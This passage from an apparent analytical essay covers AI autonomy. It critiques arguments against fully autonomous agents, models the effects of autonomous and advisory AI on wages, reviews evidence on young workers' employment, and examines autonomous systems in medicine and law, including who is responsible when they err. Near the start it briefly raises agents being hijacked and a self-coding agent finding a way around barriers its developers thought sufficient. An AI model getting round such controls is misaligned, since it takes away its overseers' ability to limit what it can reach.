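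They then consider how giving the system more control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks. But errors can compound over many steps, and anyone who hijacks an agent gains access to everything it can reach. They think the last step, to full autonomy, is different because developers of less autonomous agents still choose which code the agent can use and can, for example, block messages to third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a way around a barrier that its developers thought sufficient. They see no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

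The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the separate warning systems and found the error. The review rule favours human review here. Suppose an error costs $10 billion and the system makes one error in every million decisions. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors is worth $6,000 per decision, which would justify almost any salary. But the officers could catch this error because they could consult other instruments. Someone who had seen only the first screen would have had no better information than the computer's.

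Mitchell and colleagues discuss the case for full autonomy, which they oppose. Some researchers hope that fully autonomous systems would help explain human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence to help with climate change and hunger and to bring large economic gains, and some argue that such an intelligence would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a general intelligence. They state this position more than they argue for it, since they do not show that the benefits would remain if people kept that control.

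A second difficulty is that the paper defines a fully autonomous agent in two different ways. In the text, such an agent runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but in the table it only has to create and run new code. An ordinary coding agent meets the table's definition even if a programmer approves every command, or if it works on a separate machine with no connection to anything valuable. The ban is far more plausible for the agent described in the text, which has no effective limits. Few people would want such an agent, so the dispute would then be about which limits are effective.

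The general premise that risks to people increase as they give up control is also too strong. Mitchell and colleagues base it on research, product descriptions and news reports, not on accident rates. Robotaxis do not write their own code, so the proposed ban would not cover them, but their passengers have given up control and appear to be safer as a result. More autonomy adds ways for a machine to fail and removes some kinds of human error, so its net effect on risk has to be measured.

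Bainbridge argued that nobody should build an industrial plant if a failure would be too fast for any operator to handle, engineers cannot make the automatic response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Applied to AI agents, this rule would forbid giving an agent sole control of a missile force, but would allow a programmer to let one write and test code overnight on a spare computer.

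## How autonomous and advisory AI change earnings and employment

When a bank lets its program decide small loans alone, the loan officers it no longer needs compete for other work with the people already doing it. If other banks follow, the price of a loan decision also falls. Economists have to trace such changes through a whole economy to find out who gains and who loses, and Ide and Talamàs (2025) do this with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. They compare autonomous AI with advisory AI, which only helps a person who does the work. In their model, total output is higher with autonomous AI, but the people who know least gain more from advisory AI.

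### Workers, solvers and the cost of a question

Each person in the model has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, z, between 0 and 1. Work consists of problems whose difficulty also lies between 0 and 1, with every difficulty equally likely. A person solves a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so someone with z = 0.6 solves 60 per cent of problems alone. Only solved problems produce output, one unit each.

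People can work alone or in firms with two layers. In a firm, "workers" take on the problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a "solver". Each request takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge z needs help with a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can serve

n(z) = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. If h is 1/2, a solver can serve two workers who know nothing or five who solve 60 per cent of their problems alone. The same arithmetic limited how many driverless taxis one remote assistant could serve.

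Competition between firms sorts people into these jobs. The more knowledgeable become solvers, because a solver can apply the same knowledge to many workers' problems. If h is 1/2 and the population is spread evenly over the range of knowledge, people with knowledge above about 0.76 are solvers before AI, which is roughly a quarter of the population.

Ide and Talamàs then add computing power, which firms can rent to run AI agents that all have the same knowledge. An autonomous agent can be a worker or a solver, while an advisory agent can only be a solver. Both kinds have the same knowledge, so they differ only in autonomy, as when designers change a system's settings but keep the same model. Autonomous agents can still depend on people, because an AI worker passes the problems it cannot solve to a human solver.

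### Earnings with an AI that solves 85 per cent of problems

Suppose h is 1/2 and the AI's knowledge is 0.85, one of the cases that Ide and Talamàs plot. An autonomous agent working alone produces 0.85 on average. The model assumes more computing power than people can use, so some agents work alone, and competition sets the rent of every agent at 0.85.

A firm could instead rent one agent as a solver and hire two people who know nothing. They pass every problem to the agent, which solves 85 per cent of them, so together they produce 1.70. The firm pays 0.85 for the agent. Because firms compete for workers, the two people receive the remaining 0.85, or 0.425 each.

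If the AI is advisory, the spare agents have nothing to do, and the rent falls to zero. The same two people then share the whole 1.70 and earn 0.85 each, twice as much as with autonomous AI.

The most knowledgeable person, with z = 1, prefers autonomous AI instead. This expert can supervise 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.15), or about 13.3, AI workers. With the expert's help, these workers solve every problem and produce 13.3, of which the expert pays 11.3 in rent and keeps 2.00. Advisory AI can't be used as workers, so the expert has to hire people, whose wages are higher because free advice makes them more productive. The expert then earns only 1.24.

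The table applies the model's formulas to people with different levels of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Earnings before AI | With autonomous AI | With advisory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Average person | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Autonomous AI lowers the earnings of the people it most resembles, those with knowledge between about 0.63 and 0.95, who make up nearly a third of the population. People with less or more knowledge than this earn more than they did before AI. Advisory AI raises the earnings of roughly the bottom four fifths and lowers those of the top fifth.

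Autonomous AI raises the least knowledgeable person's earnings only if the AI is knowledgeable enough. If its knowledge is 0.425, that person's earnings fall from 0.36 to 0.27, because the best solvers leave to supervise AI workers and the remaining human workers have to rely on less knowledgeable people for help. An advisory AI with the same knowledge would raise the least knowledgeable person's earnings to 0.425.

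### Output and the owners of computing power

In the model, total output is always higher with autonomous AI, because advisory agents that nobody consults sit idle. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off in regulating autonomy: restricting AI to advice reduces earnings inequality but also output.

The size of the loss depends on the number of AI agents. If there are three per person, autonomous AI yields a total output of about 3.26 per person, of which people earn 0.71 for their work and the owners of computing power receive the other 2.55 as rent. With advisory AI, output is 0.87 per person, and all of it goes to people who work.

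In this example the conflict between workers and owners is larger than the one between workers with more and less knowledge, so the trade-off depends on who owns the computers. If everyone owned an equal share of the computing power, even the person who knows nothing would receive 2.98 with autonomous AI, more than the 0.85 they would get with advisory AI. The case for restricting autonomy to protect low earners is therefore strongest where ownership is concentrated and governments redistribute little of the rent.

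The comparison is also too favorable to advisory AI because Ide and Talamàs treat the amount of computing power as fixed. If its rent were zero, nobody would pay to build more, and advice would probably not stay free for long.

### What the results depend on

The model assumes that there is always more work than people and agents can do, so nobody is unemployed. According to Ide and Talamàs, if computing power outgrew the supply of work, everyone who knew less than the AI would lose their job, which is 85 per cent of people in the example. The remaining experts would handle the problems that the AI could not solve. The model is therefore informative about wages, but it cannot show that autonomous AI leaves employment intact, because it assumes full employment. The assumption that there is always more work is doubtful for a single bank, since only so many people want a loan.

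Computing power also has to be plentiful compared with human time, although Ide and Talamàs find that the comparison between autonomous and advisory AI still holds, with some qualifications, when computing power is much scarcer. The advice does not have to be free, as long as it is cheap.

The two-layer limit matters because it lets a problem move up only once. In the example, people with knowledge between about 0.73 and 0.85 skip the free AI adviser and ask a human solver, because the AI could rarely solve a problem that they couldn't. If they could ask the AI first and then a person, at no cost to themselves, everyone below 0.85 would in effect have knowledge of 0.85. Experts might then gain from advisory AI too, because the people they supervise would need less help. But experts would still do better with autonomous AI, which can also take over the routine work.

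The best experts gain from AI only while they know more than it does. Until then, the best expert earns 2.00 whether the AI's knowledge is 0.85 or 0.99. A better AI leaves fewer problems per agent for the expert to solve, but the expert can supervise more agents, and the two effects cancel out. If the AI's knowledge reaches 1, no problems are left for the expert to solve. An agent then rents for 1, and a person who knows exactly as much cannot charge more, so the expert's earnings drop from 2.00 to 1.00, below the 1.58 they earned before AI. The fall is sudden partly because the model measures knowledge on a single scale. In reality, an AI may match the best people in one field and lag behind them in another, so experts in different fields would lose their advantage at different times.

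Autonomous AI can harm even the most knowledgeable people if answering each question takes more than about three quarters of a solver's time.

A more serious simplification is that no worker in the model, human or AI, gives a wrong answer. Each one either solves a problem or knows that it needs help. In practice, a loan officer or a programmer has to review an agent's work because the agent may be wrong without signalling it, and this review reduces the gain from supervising 13 agents at once.

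### Young workers in exposed jobs

Experiments with AI assistants fit the predictions for advisory AI quite well. Ide and Talamàs cite one in a large company's customer-support centre, where an assistant that suggested replies made less skilled employees considerably more productive and hardly affected experienced ones. But they also cite a study that found fewer advertisements for entry-level office jobs and more for executives after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They infer from this that employers regard generative AI more as a basic co-worker than as an adviser.

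The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, and compared employment across the groups by age.

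They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 per cent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

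Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, whereas widespread dismissals would have raised it. Base pay followed a similar trend in more and less exposed jobs. This fits poorly with the model, in which all the adjustment happens through wages and everyone still has work. However, employers may be slow to change salaries, and the payroll figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

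#### Automating and assisting uses

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI matters for employment growth. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works on it with Claude. For each occupation, the researchers measured both kinds of use as well as total use, and estimated how each was related to employment growth, holding the other two constant.

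Among 22-to-25-year-olds, a one-standard-deviation increase in automating use was associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero in older groups. Assisting use had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with growth about 2.4 points higher at ages 41 to 49 and 1.5 points higher above 50. More recent data on Claude use gave similar results.

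This seems to support Ide and Talamàs, since the least experienced workers lose where AI takes over tasks, but the two papers explain the losses differently. Ide and Talamàs think AI differs from earlier software because it can acquire tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up through practice. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI mainly replaces knowledge from textbooks and formal education, which young graduates have, and makes experienced workers' tacit knowledge more valuable. In their data, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for the share of graduates.

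Automation is also a much broader category than autonomy. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a request to translate a document as automation, and even a request to edit an email followed by another to make it more casual. In both cases a person asked for the text, probably read it, and decided what to do with it. The data therefore link young people's employment to the delegation of tasks, which can happen with or without human control over the result.

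### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Other things changed around the time of ChatGPT's release. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which could have made firms cautious about hiring. Young workers may have learned less at school and university during the pandemic, and remote work may have made beginners less attractive to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for each factor in turn. The table shows the difference in employment growth for ages 22 to 25 at firms with records going back to 2018.

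| Factor allowed for | Difference in growth, in percentage points | Approximate 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here. The measure of interest-rate sensitivity is imperfect, because it comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. A better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. In a separate note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that interest rates affect overall employment, but do not think rates explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

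Education is harder to dismiss. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap, and controlling for all three factors gives a range that includes zero. This correction may not be right. If AI replaces what people learn at university, the share of graduates partly measures exposure to AI, and controlling for it removes some of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. If graduates instead faced separate difficulties after the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. The data are not enough to tell which is true, although exposed occupations that employ few graduates also declined.

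Lambert and Schindler, however, used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

The pandemic also distorts the starting point. Exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points relative to others up to mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position, and nearly all of that drop came after November 2022, when a simple return to normal would already have ended.

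National surveys show a smaller effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers was 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is compatible with no gap. The two sources give similar gaps for professional services, information and finance (23.1 and 21.3 points). They differ mainly on education, health and public administration, where the survey found that young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs. The bureau changed its population estimates in 2024, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Even so, the 19 per cent figure is best read as applying to ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm, and not to the whole American economy.

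The age pattern, the link with automating use and the continued widening make AI a plausible contributor to the decline, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The size of AI's contribution is uncertain by a factor of at least two, because the choice about education alone halves the estimate.

### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found that AI has had little or no effect on overall employment. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale compared changes in the mix of American occupations since ChatGPT's release with those during earlier waves of technology, and found no clear sign of disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys about chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records and found small effects.

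Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) report something similar in *Labor market impacts of AI*. Their measure of exposure combines the tasks language models could do and the tasks people use Claude for, giving extra weight to automated use. TechInformed reports that they found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence that hiring of 22-to-25-year-olds had slowed. According to Fortune (2026), McCrory argued in July that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. His view contrasts with the repeated warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the loss of white-collar jobs.

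These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up under a tenth of its sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. Unemployment figures can also miss a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a shop because no bank is hiring, and a study of people who already have jobs provides little evidence about people nobody hired. But the studies rule out the stronger claim that AI had already put large numbers of established workers out of work when the studies were done. Some of their data are now old, and an estimate based on chatbots in 2024 is weak evidence about agents that work for hours without help.

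### How firms use AI

The choice between autonomous and advisory AI matters a great deal in the model, and firms use both, according to Anthropic's data. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through its API (which lets companies build Claude into their own software) as automation, compared with about half of conversations on its consumer site, Claude.ai. By November 2025, augmentation led automation on Claude.ai by 52 per cent to 45 per cent (Anthropic, 2026). PPC Land puts augmentation at 53 per cent for February 2026.

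These numbers are not enough to establish a trend. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the share of automation in API use had fallen sharply, even though programmers were moving their work from Claude.ai to more automated API workflows. One reason for caution is that Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, which the index counts separately.

The June edition compares the products more directly by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code scores 0.37 points higher on average than the chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arises because people delegate more of the same kind of work to Claude Code. The median chat or office conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. The gap shrinks but does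 not disappear when the same class of model does the work, so the product itself has an effect.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a job. Only 10 per cent thought it likely that they would lose their own job within a year, but more than a third put the chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs above 60 per cent. These expectations come from keen users, nearly a third of them in computing or mathematical jobs, but they resemble the model's prediction that autonomous AI benefits people who direct it and harms those who used to do the routine work.

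#### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would be a more direct test than comparing occupations. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger attempted this in 2025 with American résumés and job advertisements, and found that fewer people entered junior roles at firms that adopted generative AI. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a firm that already plans to cut costs may both buy AI and stop hiring beginners to save money. Firms may also hire fewer people because they expect AI to improve, before they have used it much.

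Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were logging six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), the report also found that the entry-level share of technical hires had fallen from nearly 30 per cent to 9 per cent since March 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI* quotes co-founder Jack Clark, who said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". This is close to what the model predicts for the most knowledgeable people.

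The same report also suggests that human attention has become the bottleneck, a limit the model leaves out. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. A real supervisor cannot respond only to agents' requests for help and ignore the rest of their output.

Outside researchers questioned the report's motives and framing because Anthropic sells these agents and was expected to go public soon. A fall in the junior share of hires also doesn't necessarily mean that fewer juniors were hired. If a company goes from 100 technical hires a year to 300 and hires 27 juniors in both years, the junior share falls from 27 to 9 per cent.

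Evidence from other companies is similar, though it also comes from Anthropic. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews at 58 firms that use Claude, and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two thirds of the firms were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the firm had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction came from firms that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from firms not replacing people who resigned. Neely notes that because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, the results are only an indication of what is happening across firms.

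Two of these firms show why employment figures are a poor guide to human control. One cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 per cent after an agent began checking documents against its approval rules. The agent did work that people would otherwise have done, but whether it was autonomous or supervised depends on how much human checking remained. The other firm decided that it could do without junior analysts because its executives could use AI to query the company's databases themselves. The AI only assisted the executives, who asked the questions and judged the answers, but the analysts' jobs still disappeared. A ban on autonomous systems might have saved some of the reviewers' jobs, but not the analysts' jobs.

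## How autonomous systems enter licensed professions

A firm can have an agent check its documents without anyone's permission, but a company needs permission for its software to prescribe drugs because the law reserves prescribing for licensed people. Each step towards autonomy in medicine or law therefore tends to leave a public record of what the regulator allowed, what it ruled out and whose name goes on the result.

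### Four features of a profession

Sociologists have no agreed definition of a profession. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as rivals that compete for control over kinds of work. Eliot Freidson's *Professionalism* (2001) describes an ideal type in which the members of an occupation, rather than customers or managers, control its work. Four features, drawn from these accounts and from ordinary licensing law, are enough to compare the cases below. Members hold an exclusive licence for certain acts, such as prescribing a drug or conducting a lawsuit. They use discretion, because the right answer does not follow mechanically from the facts. They are personally responsible for their work, so a doctor can lose their licence over a serious mistake. They learn by doing junior work under supervision, as well as through the formal study that Freidson emphasizes.

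Abbott's account of discretion helps predict where machines will enter. He divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. Inference is the reasoning a professional needs when the diagnosis does not settle the treatment. If the treatment follows almost automatically from the diagnosis, outsiders can take over the work more easily.

| Feature | With advisory AI | With a system that acts alone |
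|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | Stays: a licensed person performs the reserved act | The law has to make an exception, or treat the software as a licensed person's instrument |
| Discretion | Stays in law, though automation bias can weaken it | Disappears for the cases the system finishes |
| Personal responsibility | Stays with the professional | May pass to the maker, or stay with a professional who took no part |
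| Training through junior work | At risk if a senior no longer needs a junior's help | Disappears for the cases the system finishes, unless someone pays for practice |

Advisory AI has a large effect only in the last row, for much the same reason that executives no longer needed junior analysts once they could query a database with AI.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR to detect this damage. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. An employee of an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software immediately advises the clinic, without a doctor reading the photographs first, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year.

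The authorization was based on a trial led by Michael Abràmoff, the founder of the company that made the test. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinal disease, and compared the software with specialist graders who had retinal scans and photographs covering more of the retina. The software detected 87.2 per cent of the people with more than mild disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The photographs taken for the software were good enough for a result in 96.1 per cent of cases.

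In the trial, 23.8 per cent of participants had the disease. Among 1,000 such patients with usable photographs, the software would refer 208 of the 238 who had it and miss 30. It would also refer 71 of the 762 who didn't. About 4 per cent of the people it cleared would have the disease, and about a quarter of those it referred would not. Both errors may be caught later, since a missed patient should have another test in a year and a specialist would examine anyone wrongly referred.

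The test is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The software is not allowed to treat anyone or look for other eye diseases, so eye specialists still make the final diagnosis and provide all treatment. In Abbott's terms, the specialists gave up a task that required little inference.

The company now sells the test as LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*, and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a study the company funded, tested a version with a cheaper handheld camera at eight primary care sites. A rival system, EyeArt, followed with FDA clearance in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, by Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), reports three validation studies of another rival, AEYE-DS,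 with more than 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the maker of AEYE-DS, so companies that sell these systems have produced much of the evidence in this field.

### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which is required for sale in the EU, for its ChestLink software. If ChestLink classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, it writes and issues the report without a radiologist. Radiologists report on all other images.

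Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the software on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal images, or 99.1 per cent, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3 per cent. However, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images. It could therefore have reported 7.8 per cent of all the X-rays without a radiologist, though the share would be larger in a clinic that mostly sees healthy people. It also cleared the ten abnormal images it missed, so about one in thirteen of the images it cleared was abnormal. Only one of the ten showed something critical.

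A CE mark lets a company sell such software but does not by itself let a hospital do without the radiologist. Under a 2013 EU directive on radiation protection, a practitioner has clinical responsibility for each medical X-ray, which includes evaluating the result. National law determines how far a practitioner can meet that duty by relying on certified software.

### Prescriptions in Utah

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that can waive state rules for companies testing AI, for a limited time and under supervision. The office's first medical agreement, with the company Doctronic, took effect in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. Patients prove their identity, photograph the label of a drug they already take and answer questions about side effects and other medicines. The software then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.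 It is not allowed to start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances such as opioids.

In the first of the pilot's three phases, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. On the ten-level scale, the software moves from level 5 to level 7 and beyond. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from an American consumer advocacy group, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". This description of the plan is accurate, but whether it is a fault depends on what doctors would have caught with continuous review.

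#### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient might otherwise stay on an outdated drug for months or years. Doctronic had argued the opposite in its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), claiming that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient or by asking a standard set of questions.

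These positions are compatible, since the board describes what doctors should do and the company describes what many of them do. If doctors often renew prescriptions with little review, software that asks about side effects every time could be an improvement. If they usually reassess the patient, the software needs to match a much higher standard. A study of how Utah's doctors handled renewals before 2026 would help settle which is more common.

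The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The board's chairman, Alan Smith, later summed up the message as "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report. The state, rather than the software, had taken away the control that Freidson considered central to a profession. The board has since set up a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office.

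*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early update from the office, said the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months. The office knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits. In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the office.

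Utah also tightened the condition for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 renewals in total, an average of little more than one for each of the nearly 200 drugs on the list. It now needs 250 within each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

#### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the software also decides whether a patient needs a drug. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It is not allowed to prescribe pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding.

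ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports the company's terms for reducing doctors' review in three stages. Two doctors independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 patients after that, the software prescribes directly and a doctor reviews each case later, at least once a week. From then on, a doctor checks a tenth of the prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes a single doctor at first, then daily reviews, then a weekly sample.

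To advance, the software must agree with doctors in 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious harm. Neither test is very demanding. Nolla already reports agreement above 96 per cent, and even if 500 patients have no serious event, the true rate could still be almost 0.6 per cent. These tests may be good enough for acne creams, which a patient can stop using, but they would not be for a heart drug.

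High agreement with the software may also come from doctors who approve every request unread, and a higher threshold does not rule this out. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's pilot for psychiatric drugs requires more than 98 per cent agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. A better comparison is with how often reviewers agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports early data from Doctronic in which reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

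It is also unclear whether a state can authorize any of this. Federal law governs medical devices, while state law governs the practice of medicine, and Doctronic's executives say their software falls under the practice of medicine. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA permission. Law professor Sara Gerke points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether Nolla's software is a device that needed federal review before the pilot began.

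### A law firm built on software

In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorized Garfield.Law, an AI law firm that helps businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. According to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025), it acts only for claimants, charges £2 for a letter, and can draft claim forms and settlement letters. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* adds that other law firms can use it under their own names, and that its founders were considering taking on small claims about housing disrepair.

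It is less autonomous than IDx-DR, although newspapers called it an AI law firm. The SRA said when it announced the authorization that the software would not propose case law, where language models often invent sources, and would take a step only with the client's approval. A client who knows nothing about court procedure would have the authority and time to stop a bad claim form but probably not the knowledge to recognize one.

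Unlike Utah, the regulator did not need to waive any rule about who may practise, because it licensed a company with a solicitor in charge. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* still listed the firm in June 2026, with its co-founder Philip Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance. The licence covers conducting litigation and speaking in court, among other reserved activities. The work is still formally restricted to licence holders, but one solicitor can now meet that requirement for more letters than any one person could write.

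### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. After an accident, these operators take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane. Accounts of the crash tended to focus on the pilots' mistakes, although years of reliable automation had left them with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

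The opposite problem is a responsibility gap, a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004). If a machine learns its behaviour, its maker may be unable to predict what it will do and its user may be unable to control it, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible.

| System | Whose name is on the result | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No eye doctor's; the clinic passes on the software's result | The maker, by contract |
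| ChestLink | No radiologist's on the images it clears | A practitioner keeps clinical responsibility; the rest depends on national law |
| Utah's pilots | A licensed doctor's | The company, which must have insurance or funds to cover claims; patients can also sue the doctor |
| Garfield.Law | The firm's | The firm and its named solicitors |

Utah's pilots fit Elish's description best. Every prescription is issued under a supervising doctor's licence, but in the last stage of Nolla's pilot the doctor has to review only one in ten. If one of the other nine harmed a patient, the label would name a doctor who had never seen the case.

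In Doctronic's case the state has partly removed this crumple zone. Its licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's statement, in its published answers, that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The exemption may also perversely give a doctor who studies and approves a case less protection than one who never looks at it, because the first doctor does more than serve as the named prescriber.

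If no doctor can be held responsible, a responsibility gap might open, but the agreement mostly closes the financial part of it. It leaves patients' legal remedies unchanged, and the office requires companies to carry insurance or set money aside and forbids them to disclaim liability broadly. A gap remains in professional discipline, because Doctronic can lose its place in the pilot but no individual risks losing a licence as a careless doctor does. This is a real loss if the fear of losing a licence makes doctors careful, and less of one if it mainly makes them defensive.

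IDx-DR better protects the family doctor from blame for the system's errors, because its maker accepts liability for readings the doctor could not have checked. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this arrangement exceptional. But it may not help every patient. A system that misses 30 of 238 cases is performing as the company told the FDA it would, so a patient among the 30 might struggle to show that anybody was at fault.

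Young's responsibility at Garfield matches his control, so he is not in a crumple zone, though his position resembles one. According to Scottish Legal News, in *England: First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*, named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work, and a single solicitor could hardly read every £2 letter at a large scale. But Young helped to found the firm and can decide what the software may do, so he exercises control over the design rather than over each letter. A junior solicitor hired to sign the letters would be in a much worse position.

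Professionals who take the blame for an AI's mistakes are sometimes at fault themselves. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented, which the lawyers could have discovered by looking the cases up.

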